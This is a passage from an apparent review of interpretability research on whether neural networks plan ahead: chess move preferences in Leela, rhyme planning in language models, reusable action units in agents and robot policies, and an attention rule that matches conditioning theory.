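The quiet moves that replaced the sacrifices suggested that the late layers prefer safety. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they multiplied every move's probability by its effect on a feature and added the results:

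preference = π(*m*₁)Δ*c*(*m*₁) + π(*m*₂)Δ*c*(*m*₂) + …

Here π(*m*) is the probability the layer gives move *m*, and Δ*c*(*m*) is how much the move changes the feature. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's king by 30 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a preference of 0.6 × (−30) + 0.4 × 10 = −14. If the final layer gives them 0.2 and 0.8, its preference is +2. In the real network, the earlier layers favoured attacking moves, while the later ones gave more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

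The researchers then edited the activations after layer 13 to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats. They had calculated the edit's direction from ordinary games and chosen its strength using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. With this edit, Leela solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random edits of the same kind had much less effect, so the preference for safe play evidently contributes to the wrong answers.

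This figure probably overstates how many forgotten solutions the edit recovered. Most of them are sacrifices, so anything that makes the network more aggressive will tend to produce correct answers, whether or not an earlier layer had found them. On the set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so the edit does more than recover existing answers. It also caused 129 new errors while correcting 519, which means that playing cautiously had been correct in some positions.

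The network probably prefers safety because quiet moves are usually better in ordinary games, and it applies this lesson to unusual positions where it is wrong. Leela learns to match the results of the engine's search, giving each move a probability in proportion to how often the search explored it. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles and found that, on average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, they would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution rather than towards safer moves.

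The last layer can improve some decisions and worsen others. With the search program restored, the engine could eventually solve the forgotten puzzles, but it needed more search when using the final layer's suggestions than when using the previous layer's. On puzzles the network already solved, the final layer's suggestions worked better.

A wrong move is weak evidence that a policy cannot look ahead, because Leela can miss a checkmate in two even when its activations contain the follow-up move and that information affects its choice. Finding a look-ahead mechanism also does not tell us which move the network will play.

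Heuristics affect the choice of move at different stages in the two games. In the Sokoban agent, they shape a path as it is built: straight extensions are stronger than turns, and the agent usually follows the first path to connect. In Leela, a general preference for safe moves competes with the result of look-ahead. Predicting either policy therefore requires knowing how strong the competing influences are in a given position, as well as whether the network has a plan. Sandmann and colleagues have not yet found the components that implement Leela's preference for safety, and they tested its causal role in only one network, although forgotten puzzles also occur in other versions of Leela.

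## Do language models write towards a word they have already chosen?

A language model outputs one token at a time, but it could choose a word before outputting it, just as a person can settle on the last word of a sentence before saying the others. The architecture allows this. Leela works out each move from the current position alone, but a language model keeps the vectors it computed for earlier tokens and can use them, through attention, for every later token. If one of those vectors specifies the last word of a line, that information stays available while the model writes the words before it.

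### A couplet about a rabbit

Researchers have mostly tested this with rhyming couplets, where the sound of the last word is predictable a line ahead but the words leading up to it are not. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing most of the line before selecting a word that rhymed and made sense, or it could have selected "rabbit" first and written a line that led there.

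Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a few features to predict the output of part of a layer from its input. This let them trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Tracing back from "rabbit", they found features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

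Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" from another poem, tried at one prompt token at a time, changed the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

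Changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which favour phrases like "like a", and the comparison disappeared when "habit" replaced "rabbit". In a poem about the moon, adding "green" as the planned word changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Lashley inferred from slips in speech and typing that later items are active before their turn, and here the experimenters could observe such an item and change it.

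*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features, or the model does not always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model, so later studies have used models with published weights.

### Choosing a word and preparing for it

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning in text into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to output that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to output words that prepare for it. For example, a model might read "The capital of Texas" and continue with "is Austin". If a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" causes the model to output "Austin" later, that is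 forward planning. It is probably not backward planning, because "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was.

Both parts of the definition require an intervention, since a probe can predict later outputs that the model has not planned. Hanna and Ameisen found a likely example in story writing. They asked models for a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes did well for some models. But when they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The sentences also did little to prepare for a particular animal. One described "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" fit many other animals.

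The choice between "a" and "an" is the shortest case of backward planning. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the noun has to influence the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five were usually right when the answer was "a". The two smallest never chose "an", while the largest chose it more than 80% of the time when it was needed.

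Transcoder features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not have this effect. Neither intervention had much effect when the correct article was "a", which seems to be a default that the noun's features sometimes override.

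The "accountant" features seem to promote "an" mostly through other features, because changing them had much weaker effects when the researchers held all the other features fixed. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, though this is less plausible for another of their tasks, in which the model reads that there were five dogs and four of them left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". The smaller models often produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they had computed the number without using it to choose the verb. A Spanish version with "el" and "la" gave little evidence of planning in any of the models.

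### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Longer lines allow more preparation. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "king" and those that rhyme with "light". To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated

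steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for lines ending in the new rhyme − average activations for lines ending in the old one)

They took these averages at one layer and one token, usually from 85 lines for each rhyme. They then added the vector at the same layer and token position while the model continued a new line. Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

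By itself, this is weak evidence of a plan. The vector for the last word has to represent how the line ended, so editing it may be much like changing the prompt. The model could then use the altered sound only when it reached the rhyme.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. For example, they might give it only "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had written those words to lead up to a rhyme with "brick", it should complete them with "trick", or another rhyme, more often than chance. All the models did so. When the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, its lines also led to that rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

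This suggests at least some backward planning, although the steering vector may carry meaning as well as sound. A vector averaged over lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" could make a model write about light, which would make "light" a likely ending even without a plan to rhyme.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. Steering a model from "heart" to "eye" at the question mark also shifted the article from "a" towards "an". This happened in all 23 models, including some as small as those that never chose "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's test. The two results are compatible because Maar and colleagues' steering vector, which is averaged over whole activations, may contain information about the article itself. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features associated with the noun, so their experiment is better evidence that the noun affects the article.

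The models also seem to represent a rhyme's sound more reliably than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two of the strongest models to end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. The word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. If a model represents only the sound, it has narrowed down the last word but hasn't yet chosen it.

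### A rhyme without much preparation

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether their Qwen3 models prepare for a rhyme. The largest completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme, and 80% when matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Its features suggest that it starts most second lines with little planning. As the line nears its end, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This brings in features for the rhyme's sound, which then make suitable words more likely. Strengthening the "near the end" features early in the line made most models rhyme more than two words sooner than usual.

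The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those for a different sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words between the two rhymes also changed more than random sampling would explain.

However, the new words were no better suited to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered versions of each line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model was about as successful at completing the original lines with that rhyme as the lines it had written while steered towards that rhyme. If it had planned backwards, it should have done better with the steered lines.

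This conflicts with the results of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models, but the difference may come from the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line's words could suggest the rhyme, and even a slight tendency to do so could raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered towards the rhyme, which may have hidden a small contribution from the second line's words. The results are consistent with weak preparation, but not with the extensive rewriting that Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

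Models may sometimes prepare for a word only a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, the largest Qwen3 model had a feature for the specific last word before writing it, such as a "night" feature just before "in the night". Strengthening that feature in the middle of a children's story changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Larger models more often adapted the preceding words in this way, but few outputs made sense, contained the chosen word and prepared for it.

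### At the line break or at the last word?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the intervention changed the rhyme only when applied at the line break. Among the models Maar and colleagues studied, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) searched for the site where intervening is effective in fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

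Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in many of these models, with higher accuracy in the larger ones. The researchers then tested whether the models used that information. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as a first line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations for a single token from the second run into the first and counted how often the model then rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results for six of the models when the researchers copied the token's activations at every layer.

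| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word | New rhyme after replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 100 samples but only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The contrast between Gemma-3 27B and the others is still very large, and a separate steering-vector experiment showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family. The other large models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but they apparently did not use it and instead took the sound from the last word of the first line.

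In Gemma-3 27B, replacing the last word's vector changes the rhyme in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, where replacing the line break's vector starts to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they let the altered last word affect the line break only through these heads, the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. Replacing the line break's entire vector at the best single layer produced it 63% of the time, so the effect through the five heads was about 90% as large.

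Maar and colleagues found that this model can use either the last word or the line break. When they blocked attention to both, it could no longer complete the task well, but blocking attention to only one did much less damage. An intervention at one site can therefore fail because the model gets the same information from the other.

### The September stress test

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the first experiments, the prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final rhyme. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and added one for a different word, intervening at one token at a time. The intervention had an effect only at the last token of the prompt or, in one of seven setups, at the token before it. In only two of the setups, the new word became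 likely enough to change the text, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

This is poor evidence that the models choose the rhyme at that point. An edit at the last token has the most direct route to the next word, so even random features had their largest effects there, though these were far smaller. A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model no words to write before it.

Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the third line break, so that the model had to write the whole fourth line, and applied the intervention there. One poem's third line was "She wandered in the dark about", and the word to add was "around". Gemma 2 2B wrote "Around the town, she went about." The line began with the new word but still ended with the old rhyme. In this setup, "around" was the first word in 703 of 720 lines across the poems.

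The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these repeated "around" at the end. Excluding those, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other setups showed no clear change. Jacopin sampled 8,640 lines in total, including those written without the intervention, and found no reliable effect on the rhyme.

These experiments may have failed because Jacopin added the wrong features. Jacopin searched for features that promote rhyming words as output, which may not be the ones that carry a plan, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from the model's answer. A further experiment avoided this problem by replacing the line break's activations at every layer with those from a poem whose third line ended in a different rhyme. Gemma 2 2B then produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with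 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The replaced vectors contained information about the rhyme, but changing them had no detectable effect on the end of the line.

The result concerns the line break, so some information about the rhyme could still be in place early. Ma and Rui redirected the rhyme of a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 59% of samples by replacing the last word of the first line. Jacopin's interventions had no effect at the corresponding position in a Llama model of the same size. The results probably differ because Ma and Rui changed the sound the model had to match, whereas Jacopin added a feature that promoted a particular word as the next output.

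### Size, hidden plans or improvisation

Jacopin considers three explanations for the difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of which is that only larger models plan at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning might come late. During training, the correct text replaces the model's own output at every step, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives "an" and can then predict the noun. It has little need to plan until it has exhausted easier ways to improve. They suggest that training by reward, where a model must continue from its own mistakes, might create more pressure to plan.

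Size cannot fully explain the difference, however. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed almost no effect at the line break, while Gemma-3 27B showed a large one. The much smaller Gemma2 9B also showed a large effect in the steering experiments. Something about how Google designed or trained the Gemma models must also matter, but Ma and Rui do not know what.

Another possibility is that small models have plans that the tools cannot detect. Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break at every layer, which makes a hidden plan there unlikely. The model could still form a plan a few words into the next line, or recover one from the last word of the first line.

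The remaining explanation is improvisation, in which the model chooses the rhyme only when it is due. The features that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen3 mostly fit this, since they bring in the rhyme sound near the end of the line. Pure improvisation fits less well with the results of Maar and colleagues, whose unfinished lines suggested the right rhyme more often than chance in every model. Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest account of the small models, but doesn't treat it as established because it rests on failures to find a plan.

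Repeating the replacement experiment on models that differ only in size would test the first explanation. If that explanation is right, the line break should control the rhyme only in models above some size, and in all of those.

Researchers could test whether a model plans its rhyme or improvises it by giving it two first lines with different rhymes, each followed by the same opening words of a second line. They could then swap all the activations for those opening words between the two cases, leaving the first lines unchanged. If the final rhyme changed, information that determines it would already be somewhere in those activations. If it did not change, the model would probably be taking the sound from the first line when it needed it.

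A changed rhyme could mean only that the model had carried the sound forward. To establish backward planning, the researchers would also have to let the model write more of the line after the exchange, then remove the first line and the last word. If the model had planned backward, the remaining words should lead to the new rhyme more often than words written towards the old rhyme do.

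## Do policies learn reusable units of several actions?

A plan for a rhyme or a checkmate specifies one later output. A policy might also have a code for a whole subtask, such as adding sugar to coffee, that controls several actions and works in more than one task. Psychologists call such a unit a schema, and in the 2000s they disagreed about whether people need schemas to carry out everyday routines.

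### Making coffee without schemas

Lashley's argument against chains led many theorists to propose a hierarchy, in which a unit for making coffee activates units for its subtasks, which activate units for single actions. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice built a computer model of this kind in 2000. *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004) replaced the hierarchy with a recurrent network that learned the coffee task. The network's activations carry over from one step to the next, as in the Sokoban agent. Every connection contributes to many actions, and no unit stands for a subtask.

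They illustrated their objection to separate units with a waiter who makes coffee each morning for three customers. One takes no sugar, one takes one scoop and one takes two. A single unit for adding sugar cannot vary the amount, and a separate unit for each customer would not capture how much the versions have in common. A recurrent network can use similar internal states for the different versions, so that it reuses most of what it has learned about adding sugar, but the states differ enough for it to stop at the right time.

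| | Hierarchical model (2000) | Recurrent network (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of subtasks | The designers build them in | They emerge from learned connections |
| Order of actions | Each unit waits until the right earlier actions are complete | The internal state carries information about earlier steps |
| Errors | Weak control from above causes omissions, and weak competition between units causes repetitions | Degrading the internal state causes errors like those of healthy people and of patients |
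| Goals | Goal units help control behaviour | No separate goal units |

The hierarchical model reproduced many kinds of error but not two patterns seen in patients with brain damage. These patients sometimes repeat an entire subtask after doing something else, and omissions make up a larger share of the errors in patients who make more errors overall.

Cooper and Shallice replied in 2006 in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*. They simulated both models and concluded that behaviour depends on explicit schemas and goals. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) answered in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that their critics had mistaken superficial implementation details for fundamental theoretical problems. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also criticised the network, arguing that the way it learned was implausible and that it could not account for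 goal-directed behaviour.

Experiments with people have supported each side on different points. The recurrent network predicted that people would make more slips at the next decision point if they were interrupted in the middle of a subtask rather than at its end. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this by repeatedly interrupting people as they made coffee. But two experiments in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* found that people readily adapt a routine to new circumstances, and that their choice of action depends on more than which steps have usually occurred together. *The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) later combined a hierarchy with learning that gradually reduces the need for top-down control.

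The recurrent network shows that a system can produce organised routines without a dedicated unit for each subtask. The system could still represent each subtask as a pattern across many units. To find out, researchers have to look for such a pattern and test whether it controls a series of actions in new contexts.

### Goals inside a network that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in networks trained to predict expert agents' next actions. The agents had to visit coloured squares in a set order while avoiding walls and all other colours. In one version, the agent moved around a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" walked on a 4 × 4 grid with four colours, and the network controlled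 its eight joints. The training data contained only observations and actions, without rewards or labels for the agents' goals.

In the grid world, the colours always came in four fixed pairs, here called A, B, C and D. Each of the sixteen training tasks consisted of three pairs, such as A-C-B or D-B-A. The test task was A-B-C-D-A-B, which is twice as long. It's also harder than a random new order, because none of its transitions between pairs (A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A) occurred in training. The ant trained on sequences of three colours, and every transition in its four-colour test was also new.

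Linear probes could partly identify which pair a grid agent was heading for. Their accuracy rose from about 30% to about 50% halfway through the six-layer network. Guessing among the four equally common pairs would give 25%. Perfect accuracy is impossible because an agent's first few steps are often consistent with several goals. The probes' confidence in the correct goal increased as the agent took more steps towards it.

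The researchers then tested whether they could use these activations to control the network. They froze its weights and trained a matrix *U* for each goal, which changes the activations *e* in a middle layer:

new *e* = *e* + *Ue*

Because the change depends on *e*, the same matrix has different effects in different situations, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount each time. For example, a matrix that adds half of the second number to the first turns (1, 2) into (2, 2), but (1, 4) into (3, 4).

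The networks completed the new sequences at a high rate when the researchers switched on the matrices in the right order, and the method worked best near the middle layer. This is good evidence of reusable units, since the same matrix worked after a transition that the network had never seen. However, the researchers used labels to train the matrices and to decide when to switch from one to the next.

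### A second network that learns when to switch

To do without labels, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network, the metacontroller, to choose the matrices. At every step, it proposes a code of eight numbers and computes a switch value β between 0 and 1:

current code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × previous code

Another part of the metacontroller turns the current code into a matrix. When β is 0, the old code stays and the agent continues with the same subtask. When β is 1, the new code replaces the old one.

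The metacontroller learned to improve the frozen network's predictions of the experts' actions, with a penalty on how much information its codes contained. During training it could read the whole sequence, including future steps, so it could identify an agent's goal before the agent reached it. The training did not explicitly reward rare switching, but β settled close to 0 or 1 and jumped when the agent changed goals.

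The researchers tested the codes by reusing them in new situations. In the ant task, switching to a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%, although the codes came from other layouts. Activating a code for colour 1 just after the ant reached colour 0 raised the success rate for that untrained transition from 10% to 24%. The codes therefore transfer, but not reliably. The researchers had collected them from randomly generated behaviour, which probably made them noisier.

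Finally, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the part that reads ahead with a policy that chooses codes based on past and present activations, and trained this policy by reward, a method they call internal reinforcement learning. The agent received a reward only if it completed the whole test sequence. The original network did this about once in a million attempts when it generated actions by itself. By comparison, an agent that chose among the four pairs at random, and always reached the one it chose, would get all six right once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts.

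Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. The ant's score is relative to an expert that completed only about 70% of the test episodes, so a perfect score would not mean that it always succeeded. Four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the original network's individual actions, which almost never earned a reward.
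- A metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step succeeded fairly often at first, but did not improve. Longer units evidently help an agent to learn which choices earned the reward, as well as to explore.
- CompILE, a method from 2019 that also divides demonstrations into segments, did not read the network's internal activations.
- In the remaining version, the metacontroller and the original network trained together.

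These results come from small, artificial tasks with clear subgoals. The reinforcement learning also took place on the test sequence itself, so the labelled matrices and the reused codes are better evidence of immediate transfer.

### Were the units already there?

Joint training failed, which suggests that the original network supplied much of what the metacontroller found. Kobayashi and colleagues varied the penalty on information and measured how well each version predicted actions. When the original network was frozen, allowing slightly more information at one point greatly improved the predictions, and at that point the switches matched the changes of goal. With joint training, this pattern disappeared, and most versions switched only once, at the start. A single code chosen at the start could specify an entire training task, but this conjunctive solution would work only for the sixteen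 familiar sequences, not for a new one.

The matrices also seem too simple to have created the skills on their own. In the grid world, each could alter the 256 activations along at most 16 independent directions, yet the agent had to find its way around walls to squares in new places. The frozen network must have done most of the computation needed to find those routes. Training the network for longer before it was frozen generally produced matrices that transferred better, although the matrices' own training was the same.

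The division into separate, switchable units comes more from the metacontroller than from the original network. The metacontroller has a switch, access to later steps in the sequence and a penalty that treats each new code as independent of the last, all of which favour reusable parts. It also needed clean demonstrations, and found worse units when the experts behaved less consistently. Without it, the original network mostly reproduced familiar sequences. Most plausibly, the network had learned how to reach each goal and how to recognise which goal an agent was pursuing, while the metacontroller learned to select and combine these skills.

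This partly supports both sides of the coffee dispute. Like Botvinick and Plaut's network, the original network had no designated unit for a subtask, but its distributed activations contained states that could control several actions. The size of the units also reflects the training data. In the grid world, a unit covered two colours because those colours always occurred together, and the researchers did not test whether the network could visit the first without the second.

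### Fifty actions from one look

Many robot policies output several actions at once. A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on images and text, which developers then train further to control a robot. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that most recent models for handling objects produce an action chunk, a block of *H* future actions computed from one observation:

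chunk at time *t* = (*a*ₜ, *a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*ₜ₊*H*₋₁)

In π0.5, a widely studied model from the company Physical Intelligence, *H* is 50. Chunks became popular because they reduce the build-up of small errors.

A chunk that a robot carries out without a new observation is a short plan. The sensed result of one action cannot trigger the next, which rules out the kind of chain that Lashley criticised, at least within the chunk.

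However, a chunk need not be made of reusable parts, since a lookup table that stored fifty movements for each observation would also produce chunks. A chunk also need not match a subtask, because it ends after a fixed number of actions, possibly halfway through a grasp. Kadam and Parsa add that most of these models use only the current observation, so each chunk leads to the next through the situation it produces. Such a policy is still a stimulus-response chain, except that each response is a series of actions.

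A chunk is also divided inside the network, which needs distinct information for different actions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations for π0.5's fifty actions. When they averaged the activations across the chunk and put the reconstruction back into the network, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. This result does not show that the network can reuse the actions in another order.

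### The scene or the instruction

A policy with reusable units should pick up a different object when told to, or find the same object in a new place, but robot policies often fail at both. Grant and colleagues tested five vision-language-action models, mostly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. In some tests they left the instruction empty. The table shows success rates for tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly clear and for tasks where it does not.

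| Model | Clear goal, correct instruction | Clear goal, empty instruction | Ambiguous goal, correct instruction | Ambiguous goal, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction when the scene indicated the task. The remaining model, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% to zero on the same tasks, so not every model relies on the scene. In a smaller test, π0.5 was told not to do the task and still completed it in 29 of 30 attempts.

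Probes could still identify the type of instruction from the models' later layers with over 99% accuracy, so the information was present but often had little influence. We would expect this if each scene in the training data usually came with one task. Such data doesn't require a network to separate the scene from the task, just as images in which every red object is a square don't require it to separate red from square.

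Changes in layout cause similar failures. Grant and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which small changes in object positions reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero on all LIBERO tasks, while π0.5 reached at most 38%. Success also fell to about zero when the instructions described tasks the policies had not been trained on. Policies that score over 90% on the standard tests may therefore have learned where to move in familiar scenes more than how to handle the objects.

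### Replaying a movement in the wrong place

Grant and colleagues tried to find the cause by copying activations between tasks. They recorded a model's activations as it carried out task A, then inserted them while the model viewed the scene for task B and received B's instruction. They reasoned that the robot should look for a cup in the new scene if the activations represented "pick up the cup", but repeat its old movement if they represented a path through space.

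π0.5 followed the old path 99.6% of the time over 1,968 episodes, and completed task B in only 2.6% of them. These percentages exclude moments when the action was about equally similar to both paths, which were rare for π0.5 but made up 60% of steps for X-VLA. SmolVLA and GR00T followed the old path 52.1% and 57.0% of the time. For GR00T, the figure was only 6.7% when the researchers compared the speed and direction of the robot's hand instead.

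The researchers conclude that the models learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed places in the workspace, but the experiment does not establish this for π0.5. The researchers overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, the part that generates movements, for all fifty actions at every step. A network that had located the cup from the image would already have turned the cup's position into motor commands by those layers. Copying those commands would make the robot repeat the old movement whether or not the network had used the cup's position to produce it.

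A test on a real robot arm strengthens this objection. Inserting activations from one task while the arm was doing another made it perform the first task in 26 of 26 attempts, and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. Random changes of the same size did so only once in 48 attempts. When the target object was moved by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 attempts with the inserted activations. Without them, it went to the new position, so the policy could evidently use what the camera showed. The failures on altered layouts are real, but replaying late activations does not explain them.

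Other interventions suggest that the goal and the movement are partly separate. Several of these models have one part that processes images and text and another that generates actions. Without an instruction, four of the five models chose the right goal again after an edit to the image-and-text processing at the positions where the instruction would normally be, but not after an edit for the wrong task. A code that selects a goal and leaves the movement to another part of the model is closer to a reusable unit than a recorded path is, provided it also works in new layouts.

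### Features for events and for the future

Researchers can search for smaller units with sparse autoencoders, although the resulting features may be combinations of the network's own parts. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) sorted the features of seven robot policies into three groups. Memorised features respond to particular episodes, objects or fragments of movement. Reactive features respond to the present situation across many episodes, such as when the robot is grasping something. Predictive features carry evidence about later states or actions.

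Some of the policies were world-action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. Predictive features were clearest in a model that generates future images before choosing its actions, partly because the analysis included its activations for those images. The researchers also counted a feature as predictive if it correlated with later actions, but such a correlation, like a probe's result, does not show that the feature causes those actions.

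Mai and colleagues also found that policies with similar success rates can behave very differently. On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded 96.6% of the time and a world-action model called Cosmos Policy succeeded 98.0% of the time. But by the end of an episode, π0.5 had displaced objects other than the intended one by about nineteen times as much, on average, as Cosmos Policy had.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether features affect behaviour. They used the robot's hand path, camera images and gripper state to locate events such as grasps and releases. They then looked for features that spiked, rose or fell around those events, and strengthened or suppressed those features while the robot worked.

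Changing single features of this kind measurably reduced OpenVLA's success. In π0.5, the image-and-text part barely responded to such changes, but changing almost any selection of highly active features made the action expert fail. If so many different edits cause failure, a failure after suppressing a "grasp" feature is weak evidence that the network has a reusable unit for grasping. It would be much better evidence if activating the feature at another point in a task made the robot grasp whatever object was there.

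Grant and colleagues describe one study that comes closer to such a test. Li (2026) averaged π0's activations for each of two tasks' instructions and gradually shifted from one average to the other, which made the robot chain the two behaviours into a new task. But Li also found that π0 linked object names to the objects' locations in the demonstrations. The robot may therefore have combined two familiar movements without being able to apply either to an object in a different location.

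## Do blocking, extinction and other conditioning effects appear in neural networks?

A network can form associations slowly, as training changes its weights, or quickly, from its current input while the weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given "Anna has the red key and Ben has the blue one" can answer a question about Ben's key because its activations encode who has which key. The conditioning effects found in animals could appear in one kind of learning and not the other, so researchers have to test the two separately.

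### An attention rule with the form of Rescorla-Wagner

The closest match with animal learning theory concerns the fast kind. For each token, attention uses three vectors, called a key, a value and a query. In linear attention, one alternative to the usual form, the network keeps a table of numbers *S* as it reads. Each token adds the tensor product of its key *k* and value *v* to the table, and a later token retrieves a value by multiplying its query by the table. A variant called DeltaNet first subtracts what the table already returns for the key:

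linear attention: new *S* = *S* + *k* ⊗ *v*

DeltaNet: new *S* = *S* + β*k* ⊗ (*v* − *kS*)

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, shows that DeltaNet's update has exactly the form of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The key corresponds to the cues present on a trial, the value to the outcome, and the table *S* to the associative strengths. *kS* is the combined prediction from all the cues present, *v* − *kS* is the prediction error, and β is the learning rate. Plain linear attention has no error term, so it learns by pairing alone, as in the theories that Kamin's blocking experiments discredited.

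Because the forms match, we can calculate how much blocking DeltaNet's rule produces. Let α stand for the whole learning rate, which was αβ in the earlier statement of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Each trial with cue A alone removes a fraction α of the error, so after *p* trials the remaining error is (1 − α)^*p*. When A and B then appear together, each gains α times the error. Their combined prediction rises by twice that amount, which multiplies the error by 1 − 2α. If the error at the start of the joint trials is *E*, B's strength after *n* of them is

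*V*(B) = α*E*(1 + (1 − 2α) + (1 − 2α)² + …), with *n* terms in the brackets

For the blocked group, *E* is (1 − α)^*p*. For a control group that first learned about an unrelated cue, *E* is 1. Everything else is the same for both groups and cancels:

blocking index = 1 − *V*(B, blocked) / *V*(B, control) = 1 − (1 − α)^*p*

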